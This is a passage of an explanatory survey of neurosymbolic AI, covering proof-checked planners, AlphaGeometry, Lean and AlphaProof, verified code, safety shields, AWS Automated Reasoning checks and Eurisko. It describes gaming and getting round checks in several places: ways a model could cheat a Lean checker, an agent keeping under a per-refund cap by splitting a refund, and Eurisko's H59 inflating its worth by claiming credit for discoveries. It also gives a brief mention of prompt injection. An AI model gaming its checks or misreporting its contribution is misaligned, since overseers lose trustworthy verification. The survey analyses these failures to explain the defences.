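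Finally, a language model can write the heuristic. If the planner generates states only by applying the action model, a bad heuristic cannot make it accept an invalid plan. But A* guarantees the shortest plan only if the heuristic is admissible. *LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026) therefore used GPT-5.6 Sol to write a heuristic for each domain and a proof that it is admissible, and a separate program checked the proof.

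For the lift domain, the model produced

h = 2W + R + F

where W is the number of passengers still waiting, R is the number aboard, and F is the number of different floors the lift still has to visit, not counting the current one. A waiting passenger must board and leave, which takes two actions, and a passenger aboard only has to leave. Suppose the lift is on floor 1 with one passenger aboard who wants to go to floor 5. Another is waiting on floor 3 and also wants to go to floor 5. Then W = 1, R = 1 and F = 2, so h = 5. The shortest plan has exactly five actions: go to floor 3, let the second passenger board, go to floor 5, and let each passenger leave.

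The proof shows that the heuristic is zero when the goal holds and that no action reduces it by more than the action's cost, which here is 1. So if the heuristic is 5, at least five actions remain. The proof covers buildings of any size, provided the task meets conditions that the program checks before it starts.

On 900 competition tasks, LeanPlan found 281 optimal plans within five minutes each, while Scorpion, a leading optimal planner, found 221. Much of this lead came from the Spanner domain, but without it LeanPlan still led 209 to 191. Scorpion did better in four of the ten domains. Writing each heuristic and its proof took about 70 minutes and cost $17 on average. The planner can reuse the heuristic without calling the language model again.

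### What planners still guarantee

Solving more tasks is no longer a classical planner's main advantage over a language model. Soundness is no longer a large advantage either. If someone has written the action model, a plan checker such as VAL can test the language model's plans, which takes little compute, and the plans it accepts are as reliable as the planner's.

Completeness is harder to replace. VAL can reject an invalid plan, but it cannot show that no valid plan exists. A security engineer may need to show this, for example, to prove that an attacker has no way into a network. A complete planner can prove it for the modelled network if it finishes its search. o1-preview did poorly on impossible tasks in 2024. Newer models may recognise more of them, but a model's statement that a task is impossible is not a proof. LeanPlan's proofs do not cover impossibility either.

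Checking that a plan is the shortest possible is also much harder than checking that it works. VAL can confirm that a 20-step plan reaches the goal, but not that every 19-step plan fails. Corrêa and colleagues tested only whether models could find any valid plan, and they say classical planners still have a decisive advantage when the plan must be optimal.

Low cost adds to these advantages. An operator can run a planner again whenever conditions change, without access to a data centre.

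### A valid plan from a faulty model

As the ring of blocks showed, a planner's guarantees depend on its action model, and VAL relies on the same model. Suppose a hospital robot with one gripper has to take a cup and a plate from the kitchen to a ward. Its pick-up action requires the gripper to be empty. The author of the model, whether a person or a language model, forgets to list "gripper empty" among the facts that the action deletes. The planner returns:

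1. pick up the cup
2. pick up the plate
3. go to the ward
4. put down the cup
5. put down the plate

VAL accepts this plan. After the first action, the gripper is still empty in the modelled state, so VAL allows the second action. The real robot would drop the cup or fail to pick up the plate. A correct plan needs seven actions, because the robot must make two trips. An optimal planner with the faulty model will therefore always choose the impossible plan over the correct one.

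Errors like this can go unnoticed in files that experts use. While running LeanPlan's preliminary checks, Pereira and colleagues found a Floortile task from the 2023 competition whose initial state listed a tile as clear although a robot was standing on it. VAL would therefore have accepted a plan that moved a second robot onto the same tile. The checks caught the error because the heuristic's proof relied on an assumption that the task violated, so they would have missed an error that did not affect the proof.

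When a language model writes the action model, the engineer needs other evidence that the action model is correct, such as a review by someone who knows the equipment or a trial on the robot. *LLMs as Planning Formalizers* (2025), a survey of this approach, notes that these action models are hard to evaluate automatically, partly because the original descriptions can be ambiguous. For example, the instruction "Bring the cup and the plate" does not specify how many objects the robot can hold.

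## Geometry and formal proof: neural proposals, symbolic checks

Mathematics largely avoids the problem of faulty action models, because a theorem's premises define the objects it concerns. Someone still has to state the theorem in a language that a program can read, and may misstate it. But if the formal statement is correct, a proof that passes the program's check establishes the theorem, even if the proof came from a neural network that nobody understands.

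### How AlphaGeometry finds a proof

In January 2024 Google DeepMind published AlphaGeometry, a neurosymbolic system for plane geometry. Its symbolic deduction engine applies geometric rules by forward chaining and uses algebra to work out angles, ratios and distances. A neural language model suggests points to add to the diagram.

Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, illustrate the method with a simple theorem. If the sides AB and AC of a triangle are equal, then the angles at B and C are equal too. The program proceeds as follows:

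1. The engine derives everything it can from AB = AC. It runs out of new statements without reaching the conclusion.
2. The language model reads the theorem and proposes a new point, D, the midpoint of BC.
3. The engine tries again. It now derives BD = DC, so the triangles ABD and ACD have three pairs of equal sides (they share AD). Their angles must match, and because D lies on BC, two of the matching angles are the ones at B and C.

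If the engine had failed again, the model would have proposed another point, and so on up to a fixed number of rounds. The engine cannot come up with D by itself, because its rules only relate points already in the diagram. The model narrows down the choice from infinitely many possible points. A bad suggestion wastes time but cannot make a proof wrong, because the engine makes every deduction.

Very few human proofs existed in a suitable format, so the team generated its own training data. They sampled nearly a billion random sets of premises and used the engine to deduce what followed. For each conclusion, a program traced back which premises and steps the proof needed. When a proof needed a point that plays no part in the theorem's statement, like D in the example, the program moved that point from the premises into the proof as an example of a useful construction. This produced 100 million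 theorems with proofs, about 9 million of which included such points.

AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading competition for school students, but the test left out problems that its input language could not express. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) reports that AlphaGeometry2 solved 84% of all IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, while the original solved 54%. Much of the improvement came from a richer language, which raised the share of problems the system could express from 66% to 88%. Among the problems each system could express, the success rate rose from about 82% to about 95%.

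### Wu's method and the symbolic baseline

Trinh and colleagues gave ten problems as the previous best result. It came from Wu's method, which the mathematician Wu Wen-tsün published in 1978 and which turns geometry into algebra. In the triangle example, we can put D at (0, 0), B at (−b, 0), C at (b, 0) and A at (x, y). The premise AB = AC then becomes

(x + b)² + y² = (x − b)² + y²

which simplifies to 4bx = 0. Unless b is 0, x must be 0, so the triangle is symmetrical and the angles at B and C are equal. The exception, b = 0, is the degenerate case in which B and C are the same point. Wu's method works out such exceptions automatically. On harder problems it has to manipulate very large polynomials, and the result is not a proof that a person could easily follow.

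A few months later, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) tested Wu's method again in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*. They translated the problems by hand for an existing geometry program, which could not express four of them. Wu's method still solved 15, including two that AlphaGeometry had not solved. On a laptop, it took less than five seconds for each of 14 problems and three minutes for the other. They also combined it with AlphaGeometry's deduction engine, without the language model.

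| Method | Neural network | Problems solved (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Wu's method, as tested by Trinh and colleagues | no | 10 |
| Deduction engine alone | no | 14 |
| Engine, with points suggested by GPT-4 | yes | 15 |
| Wu's method, as tested by Sinha and colleagues | no | 15 |
| Engine, with points suggested by hand-written rules | no | 18 |
| Engine and Wu's method | no | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry | yes | 25 |
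| AlphaGeometry and Wu's method | yes | 27 |

For comparison, Sinha and colleagues give averages of 22.9 problems for silver medallists and 25.9 for gold medallists.

A later solver, HAGeo, uses no neural network. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) describes an engine similar to AlphaGeometry's, with hand-written heuristics to choose the extra points, such as midpoints, reflections, and intersections of lines and circles. According to the survey *AI for Mathematics* (2026), HAGeo also performs at gold-medal level.

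The jump from 10 problems to 25 therefore exaggerated what the language model contributed. With symbolic methods alone, a laptop could solve 21, and better heuristics later closed most of the remaining gap. Sinha and colleagues add that even their own results were limited by the few existing programs for Wu's method. But symbolic methods were not yet this good in 2023. The algebraic half of the deduction engine, which doubled its score from 7 to 14, was new in AlphaGeometry, and HAGeo came almost two years later. Thirty published problems are also a small test. On a broader set of 231, AlphaGeometry solved 98.7%, the engine with hand-written rules 92.2%, and Wu's method 75%.

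### Proof assistants and their kernels

AlphaGeometry's language covers only part of plane geometry. Proof assistants are programs for writing and checking proofs in almost any area of mathematics, and Lean is the one AI researchers use most.

Lean treats a proof as data that a program can check. For example, a proof of "if P and Q are true, then Q and P are true" is a function that receives a proof of P and a proof of Q and returns them in the opposite order. Lean checks that the function returns what the statement requires, so it would reject a function that returned the two proofs in their original order.

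Writing long proofs in this form would be tedious, so users write tactics instead. A tactic is a program that builds part of the proof, for example by solving a set of linear inequalities. Some tactics are complicated and may contain bugs, but this does not threaten the result, because a tactic has to produce a proof in the basic form, and a comparatively small program called the kernel checks every step. Users have to trust the kernel, but not the tactics or whoever chose them, just as users of a plan checker need not trust the planner.

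Lean also lets users write "sorry" in place of a missing step, so they can work on the rest of the proof first. A file that contains "sorry" may run without errors, so anyone who relies on a Lean proof should check for it.

### AlphaProof

DeepMind's AlphaProof applies AlphaZero's approach to Lean. The list of statements that still need proof serves as the board position, and tactics serve as the moves. A network with 3 billion weights suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof will take (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*). A tree search then tries the suggestions in Lean. When a tactic splits a goal into several smaller ones, the search has to prove them all.

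AlphaZero could begin every training game from the same position, but a theorem prover needs many different theorems to practise on. The team used a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements, with many versions of each. Mistranslations did little harm because AlphaProof tried to either prove or disprove each statement, and even a wrong translation gave it a precise statement to learn from.

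For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generates many variants, such as simpler or more general versions, and trains on them before trying again. Its success rate on past IMO problems outside geometry rose with more computation, from 33.2% with two minutes on one of Google's AI chips to 43.7% with 12 hours and 58.3% with the equivalent of 500 days of training on variants.

The team tried AlphaProof on the 2024 IMO as soon as the organisers released the problems. Experts translated the five problems outside geometry into Lean by hand, so the result doesn't show whether the system could have understood the questions. Four of the five required an answer as well as a proof. A language model suggested hundreds of possible answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. It solved three of the five problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants had solved. Each took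 two to three days, far longer than contestants get. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Together the two systems scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal.

A year later, AI systems could reach this level without formal proof. According to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), Google's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model both reached the gold-medal standard in 2025, solving five of the six problems with proofs in ordinary language. In planning, too, language models caught up with symbolic programs at finding solutions. But proofs in ordinary language need a competent reader to check them, and there were soon too few such readers.

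### The 722 manuscripts

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that its model Astra had solved ten long-standing problems in mathematics and computer science. Quartz (2026) reported that all ten came with Lean proofs without a single "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. In September the company published a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time. Whether they can is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. According to OpenAI's figures, reported in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*, finding the solution took 88 hours, and formalising and verifying it took another 17.

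On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, sorted into 372 groups of related results. They came from an unreleased model that had worked on roughly 4,000 problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that only about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof.

The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes this to a sign error that invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. Infobae reports that he is concerned about the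 results without a Lean proof, which make up more than half, and thinks some of them will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

A kernel catches a sign error that breaks an argument, however many proofs it checks. Without a formal proof, experts with limited time have to read the manuscript, which can be extremely long. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, another Millennium Prize topic. OpenAI announced the proof on 26 October but did not release it. A committee of five physicists wants to be convinced that it is correct before its release. A Lean proof cannot show that a result is new or worth knowing, so experts would still have to judge that.

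### When the Lean proof and the paper differ

A Lean proof also does not necessarily confirm the paper it accompanies. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example. The polynomial

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave Astra a false proof of this, which factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for a translation into Lean. The factorisation is clearly wrong, because at x = 0 it gives −1, whereas p(0) is 1. The model returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted it, and a user who looked only at this result might conclude that the original proof was sound.

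They found similar discrepancies in OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes. One lemma in the paper bounds a function and its first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function, while the closest theorem in the Lean code uses m + 5. The Lean theorem assumes more, so it is weaker than the lemma and does not confirm it. In another case, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument.

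Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the main theorem. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times. The dispute is unimportant to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it matters to mathematicians because they want to learn from the paper's argument, which nobody has checked by machine.

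A mistranslation matters if it is in the theorem itself, because Lean would then have verified a proof of a different theorem. Such mistakes are easy to make. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and a formula that is correct on paper can mean something else in Lean. People also make errors in formal statements, so Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on a corrected version of miniF2F, a standard collection of formalised competition problems.

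Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving the ambiguities of ordinary language is harder than any problem a computer can solve in general. This claim is about all possible texts, and a mathematician can still check a particular translation. To trust a theorem, she has to read the formal statement and the definitions it depends on, but she can skip the proof. This reading is usually a small fraction of the work, although a statement about an advanced subject may depend on many definitions.

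### Programs that come with a proof

The same method works for software. An engineer writes a formal specification, a language model writes a program together with a proof that it meets the specification, and a checker examines the proof. Suppose the program has to find the largest number in a list. The specification could have three parts:

- The list contains at least one number.
- No number in the list is larger than the result.
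- The result is in the list.

The obvious program goes through the list and remembers the largest number so far. To prove it correct, the model supplies an "invariant", a statement that stays true throughout the loop; here, that the remembered number is one of those already examined and none of them is larger. The checker confirms that the invariant is true after the first number, that each further step keeps it true, and that it implies the specification when the list ends. The proof covers lists of every length, unlike a test, which checks only one list.

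Some languages for this purpose, such as Dafny, pass these conditions to an SMT solver, which often proves them without further help. In Lean, the model usually has to write more of the proof itself, but the user has to trust less software. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), by Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, tested language models on thousands of formal specifications. The models produced verified programs for 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for the language Rust), and 27% in Lean. The three sets of tasks differed, so only part of the gap is due to the languages. The models of 2026 probably do better.

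If the engineer forgets the last part of the specification, a useless program that ignores the list and always returns 2,147,483,647 also passes, with a valid proof. No number in the list is larger, because this is the largest value an ordinary 32-bit integer can have.

Something similar can happen in training. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) discusses a network that has to read three handwritten digits, given only the rule that the first two must add up to the third. The network can satisfy this rule by reading every digit as 0, since 0 + 0 = 0.

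A proof checker is nevertheless much harder to game than a set of tests. If a test expects 7 for the list 3, 7, 5, a model can write a program that returns 7 for that list and nonsense for all others. That program would pass the test, but it couldn't be proved correct for every list. A model could also try to cheat by leaving a "sorry" in the proof, adding a false assumption, or changing the specification to something easier. A program can detect these by searching for "sorry", listing the assumptions the proof uses, and comparing the specification with the original. Lean's public leaderboard for difficult formalisation problems automatically re-checks each submitted solution with a tool called comparator.

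A bad program can still pass if the checker has a bug or the specification has a gap. The checker's kernel stays the same from one proof to the next, so different people can examine it for years. Every new program needs a new specification, so most of the risk lies in the specification. Engineers can reduce that risk by testing the specification as well as the program. For the list 3, 7, 5, the specification should accept 7 and reject 5 and 2,147,483,647, and the version without the last part fails this test. Some requirements are harder to write down, such as how much memory the program may use or, as the British programme Safeguarded AI is attempting, what an AI system may do to the physical world.

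## Formal rules that check a neural system as it runs

Nobody can yet verify a large neural network as a whole, so some engineers check each of its actions or answers just before it takes effect.

### A shield for a water tank

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, and some errors are unacceptable even during training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) proposed putting a program called a shield between the agent and its environment to block unsafe actions. An engineer supplies a safety rule and a coarse model of the environment. An algorithm then treats the problem as a game between the agent and the environment. A state is "winning" if the agent can avoid breaking the rule from there, whatever the environment does within the limits of the model. The shield allows only actions that are certain to lead to another winning state.

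One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. While the inlet valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in every second. Whether or not the valve is open, 0 to 1 litres flow out every second. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The agent has to learn how to save energy, because it is not given the relationship between the water level and the heater's consumption.

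Suppose the valve is closed and the agent wants to open it. The algorithm works backwards from an overflow (in whole litres, with 100 already too much):

1. If the valve must stay open for one more second, 98 litres is a losing state, because 2 litres may flow in and none out.
2. If it must stay open for two more seconds, 96 litres is losing, because the tank may hold 98 litres a second later.
3. If it must stay open for three more seconds, 94 litres is losing for the same reason.

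The shield therefore blocks the agent from opening the valve above 93 litres. It also lets the agent close the valve only at 4 litres or more, since 3 litres may drain before the valve can open again. A rule that covered only the next second would allow the agent to open the valve at 97 litres, when an overflow might already be unavoidable. The full game has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

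A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can check the agent's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. Replacement also works with a network that has finished training, and the network does not need to be designed to work with a shield. But an agent whose unsafe actions are always replaced may never learn to avoid them, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

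Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in four kinds of simulation. A car learning to drive around a block still crashed at the end of training without a shield, but never crashed with one. In two grid worlds, only robots without a shield broke the rules, although some shielded robots ended up taking a longer route than necessary. Shielded agents were quicker than unshielded ones to find the best way to run a water tank. In the Atari game Seaquest, the shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, without changing the agent's overall performance. These were small problems with simple rules, so we can learn little from them about how hard it is to build a good model of a busy street.

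### When the model is wrong

The shield's guarantee holds only while the environment behaves as the model allows. Suppose a pipe bursts and the tank loses 5 litres a second, which the model rules out. The algorithm counts any behaviour outside the model as a win for the agent, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the model. The shield therefore treats every action as safe from then on. An engineer could add an alarm for this situation, but the proof would still not cover what happens after the pipe bursts.

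A more cautious model covers more situations but also blocks more actions. If the inflow could reach 3 litres a second, the highest level for opening the valve would fall from 93 litres to 90.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) extends shielding by limiting the probability of a violation instead of ruling out every possible one. Suppose the tank's worst case, full inflow and no outflow, has an independent 1% chance of occurring each second. If the valve opens at 94 litres, the tank overflows only if the worst case occurs three seconds in a row, a chance of one in a million. A shield that tolerates a one in 100,000 chance of overflow would allow the valve to open. But if the agent did this 1,000 times a day, the chance of an overflow would be about one in 1,000 each day. The limit therefore has to apply to the whole period of operation, and Marra and colleagues note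 that reasoning over longer periods can take much more computation.

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells a check for chatbots that answer questions about a company's policies. An airline might use it to stop a chatbot from promising a refund that its rules do not allow. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe the method, and another version of the paper, by An, Bayless and colleagues, gives detailed results. The check works as follows:

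1. A language model translates the policy document into logical rules. The company's experts can read, test and correct them before anyone uses the chatbot.
2. When the chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the exchange into premises and a conclusion.
3. An SMT solver compares the translations. By default, all three must agree in meaning.
4. The solver looks for a case that satisfies the rules and premises but makes the conclusion false. If no such case exists, the answer is "valid". If the conclusion can never be true, it is "invalid". If it could be either, the answer is "satisfiable", and the check does not approve it.

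In the paper's example, a park charges $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half the price with credits, which cost $0.60 for each dollar they cover, but anyone who uses credits gets at most 25% off. A 10% tax applies to what the visitor actually spends. A senior with $35.40 asks the chatbot whether she can visit, and it answers no.

Without credits, she would pay $22.50 plus the $10 fee, or $35.75 with tax, which is too much. With credits, the price before tax is $38.125. She can buy 15 credits for $9 and pay the remaining $23.125 in cash, for a total of $35.34 with tax. The solver found both cases and reported that the chatbot's answer did not follow. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, accepted the same answer when asked to judge it.

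"Valid" means only that the answer follows from the rules and what the customer said. The solver cannot check whether she is really a senior. AWS also warns in its documentation that the checks validate exactly the text they receive and do not protect against prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in a model's input.

### What the 99% measures

AWS has become more cautious in its claims about Automated Reasoning checks. *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024) promised "verifiable proof" that a response is accurate. *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) claimed "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", and *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeated the 99% figure.

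The closest figure in the research paper is for "soundness", which the paper defines as 1 minus the fraction of all checked answers that the system wrongly approved. The checked answers include those the system refused to approve. In the usual sense, soundness means that everything a method approves is correct.

An and colleagues tested the system on 563 question-and-answer pairs about policy documents, three times each, for 1,689 decisions. The answer was correct in 1,131 of these and should have failed the check in the other 558.

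| Method | Wrong approvals | Correct answers approved | "Soundness" | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks | 10 | 169 (14.9%) | 99.4% | 42.4% |
| The same with one translation | 27 | 317 (28.0%) | 98.4% | 50.2% |
| Three language models as judges, all agreeing | 30 | 366 (32.4%) | 98.2% | 52.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 49 | 622 (55.0%) | 97.1% | 67.0% |
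| SelfCheckGPT, which compares repeated responses | 118 | 976 (86.3%) | 93.0% | 83.8% |
| Approving nothing (calculated) | 0 | 0 (0%) | 100% | 33.0% |

As the last row shows, a useless system can score 100% on this measure. The tested system's ordinary accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, was only 42.4%. About one in 18 of the answers it approved was wrong, far more than a customer would expect from a figure of 99%. But it stopped 548 of the 558 bad answers and made a third as many wrong approvals as the three language-model judges. An and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that companies want to know how often a request leads to a wrong approval.

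Amazon ran this test on its own product, using data it has not published. The team made many of the bad answers by mechanically altering good ones, and acknowledges that real chatbot errors may look different. On the other hand, the test used rules that no person had corrected. In a smaller test on an airline's refund policy, several person-hours of corrections reduced wrong approvals from two to none and raised approvals of correct answers from 11 to 20 out of 44. The team had used some of the test questions while making the corrections, so part of the improvement may not carry over to new questions.

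The chatbot can also use the solver's feedback to revise an answer. In tests using policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. But the approvals came from the system itself, and repeated attempts give a chatbot more chances to find a wrong answer that passes. Reassuringly, on 14 questions that the documents could not answer, the system approved only one answer after up to ten rounds, while the other methods approved between 9 and 14.

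Formal rules offer much less assurance when nothing enforces them. *VERAFI* (Akinfaderin and Subramanian, 2026) put financial rules written in the same logic into a language model's prompt as guidance. This raised the share of correct answers by 4.3 percentage points, to 94.7%, but nothing blocked the remaining wrong answers.

### Errors in translation

The airline's policy shows how a translation can go wrong. An early passage denies a refund to anyone who did not travel on a flight that operated. A later passage lists exceptions, such as passengers the airline refused to board. The language model turned the two passages into separate rules, without making the second an exception to the first. When a chatbot correctly answered that a passenger refused boarding could get a refund, the solver reported that the situation was impossible. It also named the two conflicting rules, so a person could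 correct them.

A solver cannot settle what an ambiguous document means. The same policy offers a refund for a delay of at least five hours but does not make clear whether passengers who waited and travelled anyway qualify, so someone at the airline has to decide. *NeuroSTAR* (2026), which translates ordinary language into a logic for sequences of events, found so many ambiguities and inconsistencies in existing benchmarks that it removed 48.43% of their examples. For driving law, the main obstacle was that the law's vocabulary did not match the basic facts available to the logic.

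*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) proposes a way to detect mistranslations. A language model translates a rule into logic, back into ordinary language, and into logic again, and a solver checks whether the two logical versions are equivalent. The paper reports a test of this method on 227 rules from Texas law. The method can reveal an unstable translation, but a model that misunderstands a word the same way every time may still pass.

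AWS now offers a tool that automatically revises a policy's rules until they pass the customer's tests, as described in its *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026). The tool helps only with situations that someone thought to test. According to El Español's *El futuro de la inteligencia artificial es neurosimbólico, no estadístico*, Byron Cook, who leads Amazon's automated reasoning group, regards the gap between ambiguous human language and mathematical truth as the great challenge still ahead.

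The translation is easier for some AI agents, because the actions they request are already in a formal language. To issue a refund, an agent sends a command with an amount, which a program can compare with a limit. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) uses a language model to turn an agent's written instructions into rules in Cedar, a language for access permissions. One program checks the rules for contradictions, and another enforces them while the agent runs. The rules still have to cover the ways an agent could get around them. If a rule limits each refund to $100 but doesn't limit the total, the agent can pay out $270 in three refunds of $90.

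### Pedestrians and red lights

A shield needs facts such as the water level, and it can be no more reliable than their source. In the Seaquest test, the shield read the submarine's depth and oxygen directly from the simulator, while the agent received only the screen image. A real car has no simulator to supply these facts, so a neural network has to extract them from camera images.

The network can get these facts wrong even if every decision in training was right. Marra and colleagues describe an example from research on "reasoning shortcuts", in which a network satisfies the rules by giving its symbols unintended meanings. A car must stop for a red light or a pedestrian. Training checks only whether it stops, not what the network reported, so the network may learn to report pedestrians as red lights. Now suppose engineers reuse it in an emergency vehicle, which may cross red lights but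 must still stop for pedestrians:

| On the road | Network's report | Ordinary car | Emergency vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | nothing | drives on | drives on |
| red light | red light | stops | drives on |
| pedestrian | red light | stops | drives on (wrong) |

A solver would find nothing wrong with the emergency vehicle's decision, because it follows correctly from the rule and the reported facts.

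Training leaves too many possible meanings open. The ordinary car still stops if the network reports a red light as a red light, a pedestrian, or both, and it can report a pedestrian in the same three ways. All nine combinations give perfect decisions, but only one has the right meanings. Training on emergency vehicles as well would leave two combinations. The network would then have to report a red light correctly, but could still report a pedestrian as both a pedestrian and a red light.

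The most direct remedy is to label the pedestrians and red lights in the training images and train the network on those labels too. This takes more human work, and someone has to choose the right concepts in advance. Marra and colleagues also discuss using an existing vision-language model to supply the concepts, which takes less work but may pass on that model's mistakes. People can also correct the network's reports. Extra rules can help as well, but as the count shows, they may still leave more than one interpretation.

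In *Embodied Neuro-symbolic AI*, Bosch engineers Wickramarachchi, Francis and Oltramari (2026) propose storing a confidence score with each fact. In their example, a robot that has to tighten a screw assigns 93% confidence to having seen a screw but only 70% to the thread size. Its planner could refuse to act on the less certain fact. They have not tested the design in experiments. The design might also miss a reasoning shortcut, because a network that has consistently learned the wrong meaning may assign it high confidence.

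### Which rules a shield can enforce

A shield can enforce what computer scientists call safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. A system violates such a property at a definite moment, such as when a tank overflows. "The car must eventually reach its destination" is not a safety property, because the car could always still arrive later. A car that never leaves its parking space can satisfy a rule against collisions, so the agent is responsible for making progress.

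How much harm a slow or overly strict check does also depends on whether the system can safely do nothing, as a chatbot usually can. The AWS check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average and in the main test failed to approve 85% of the correct answers, but the company can pass those questions to an employee. A water tank keeps filling or draining while the check runs, and a car approaching a cliff has to brake well before the edge. A check on such systems must block bad actions and also leave a safe one to take. The shield's calculation guarantees a safe action in every winning state, provided that the model is right and the system starts in a winning state.

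## Eurisko and Cicero: explicit objectives and unwanted behaviour

A shield blocks actions that an engineer has forbidden in advance. Where nobody has written such a rule, a readable goal might still offer some protection, because people can inspect it before deciding whether to run the program. But two well-known programs with explicit objectives did things their developers did not want. Eurisko, from around 1980, stored its rules and its ratings of them as text that it could edit. Cicero, from 2022, chose its moves in a negotiation game by maximising a formula that fits on one line.

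### Rules with a worth

Douglas Lenat built Eurisko at Stanford University to discover new concepts and new heuristics for finding more of them. A heuristic here is a rule of thumb with conditions and actions, whereas in A* it is a numerical estimate. The program stored all its knowledge in frames called units (Lenat, *EURISKO*, 1983). Each unit had named slots, including one for the unit's "worth", a number from 0 to 1000.

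For example, the unit for an energy gun in a wargame listed the type of weapon, the unit's creator, and a second unit that described how well the gun hit. The gun's worth as a weapon fell from 500 to 100 because simulated battles showed that enough armour made a ship immune to it. A separate score for how useful the unit had been to the program's own research fell from 500 to 400 after unsuccessful attempts to find analogies with other weapons.

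Heuristics were units too, so one heuristic could work on another. Lenat gives an example involving a heuristic called H12:

1. H12 had succeeded many times. Another heuristic recommended generalising anything with such a record, and added this to the list of tasks.
2. A third heuristic noticed that H12's first condition joined several tests with AND. It made a copy of H12 with OR instead.
3. The copy passed this first condition much more often, but was no more often of any real use, so Eurisko deleted it.
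4. Eurisko then wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One was never to replace AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions. The program followed each of them only some of the time, recorded the results, and eventually kept two.

Lenat's *Starting EURISKO*, a log of a run in March 1981, shows how mechanical many of these changes were. H1 is a heuristic for specialising rules that sometimes work well but usually fail. In this run the program applied H1 to itself and produced five variants, choosing at random which slot to change. One differed from the original only in a number that controlled when to print a message. Later the program copied the unit that described "worth" and gave the copy a worth of 272 instead of 300. These changes were trivial, but they show that the ratings were ordinary data, which the rules could rewrite.

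### How H59 reached 999

One of the first heuristics Eurisko wrote, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999. Lenat's group could not at first understand what made it so good. They monitored it and found that whenever the program made a valuable new conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

The 1981 log helps explain why this worked. Tasks had a "CreditTo" label that named the heuristics responsible for them. Another rule looked up the creators of new units and deleted a creator if its products were useless and its worth had fallen to 175 or below. A heuristic's survival therefore depended on records that other heuristics could edit. H59 also added its name only to conjectures that already had a high worth, so it received credit for successes and no blame for failures.

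Anyone could read H59, its worth and the list of discoverers. The developers wanted to reward heuristics that made discoveries, but the program rewarded any heuristic whose name was on that list.

Lenat found this kind of cheating hard to prevent. The rules had full access to Eurisko's code, so they could also have changed any safeguard he added there. He eventually added a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the program could not change, though he gives no figures on how well this worked. NASA used a similar separation when it put the Remote Agent's off-switch in the conventional flight software.

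Eurisko damaged itself in other ways too. It discovered that EQ, a Lisp function that tests whether two things are the same object in memory, was faster than EQUAL, which compares their contents, and it began replacing EQUAL with EQ in its own code. This occasionally helped, but most of the replacements were bugs. Eurisko also had a heuristic for deleting all machine-written heuristics, on the grounds that they were terrible. Luckily, that heuristic was among the first that Eurisko deleted as a result.

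### Two spare sailors

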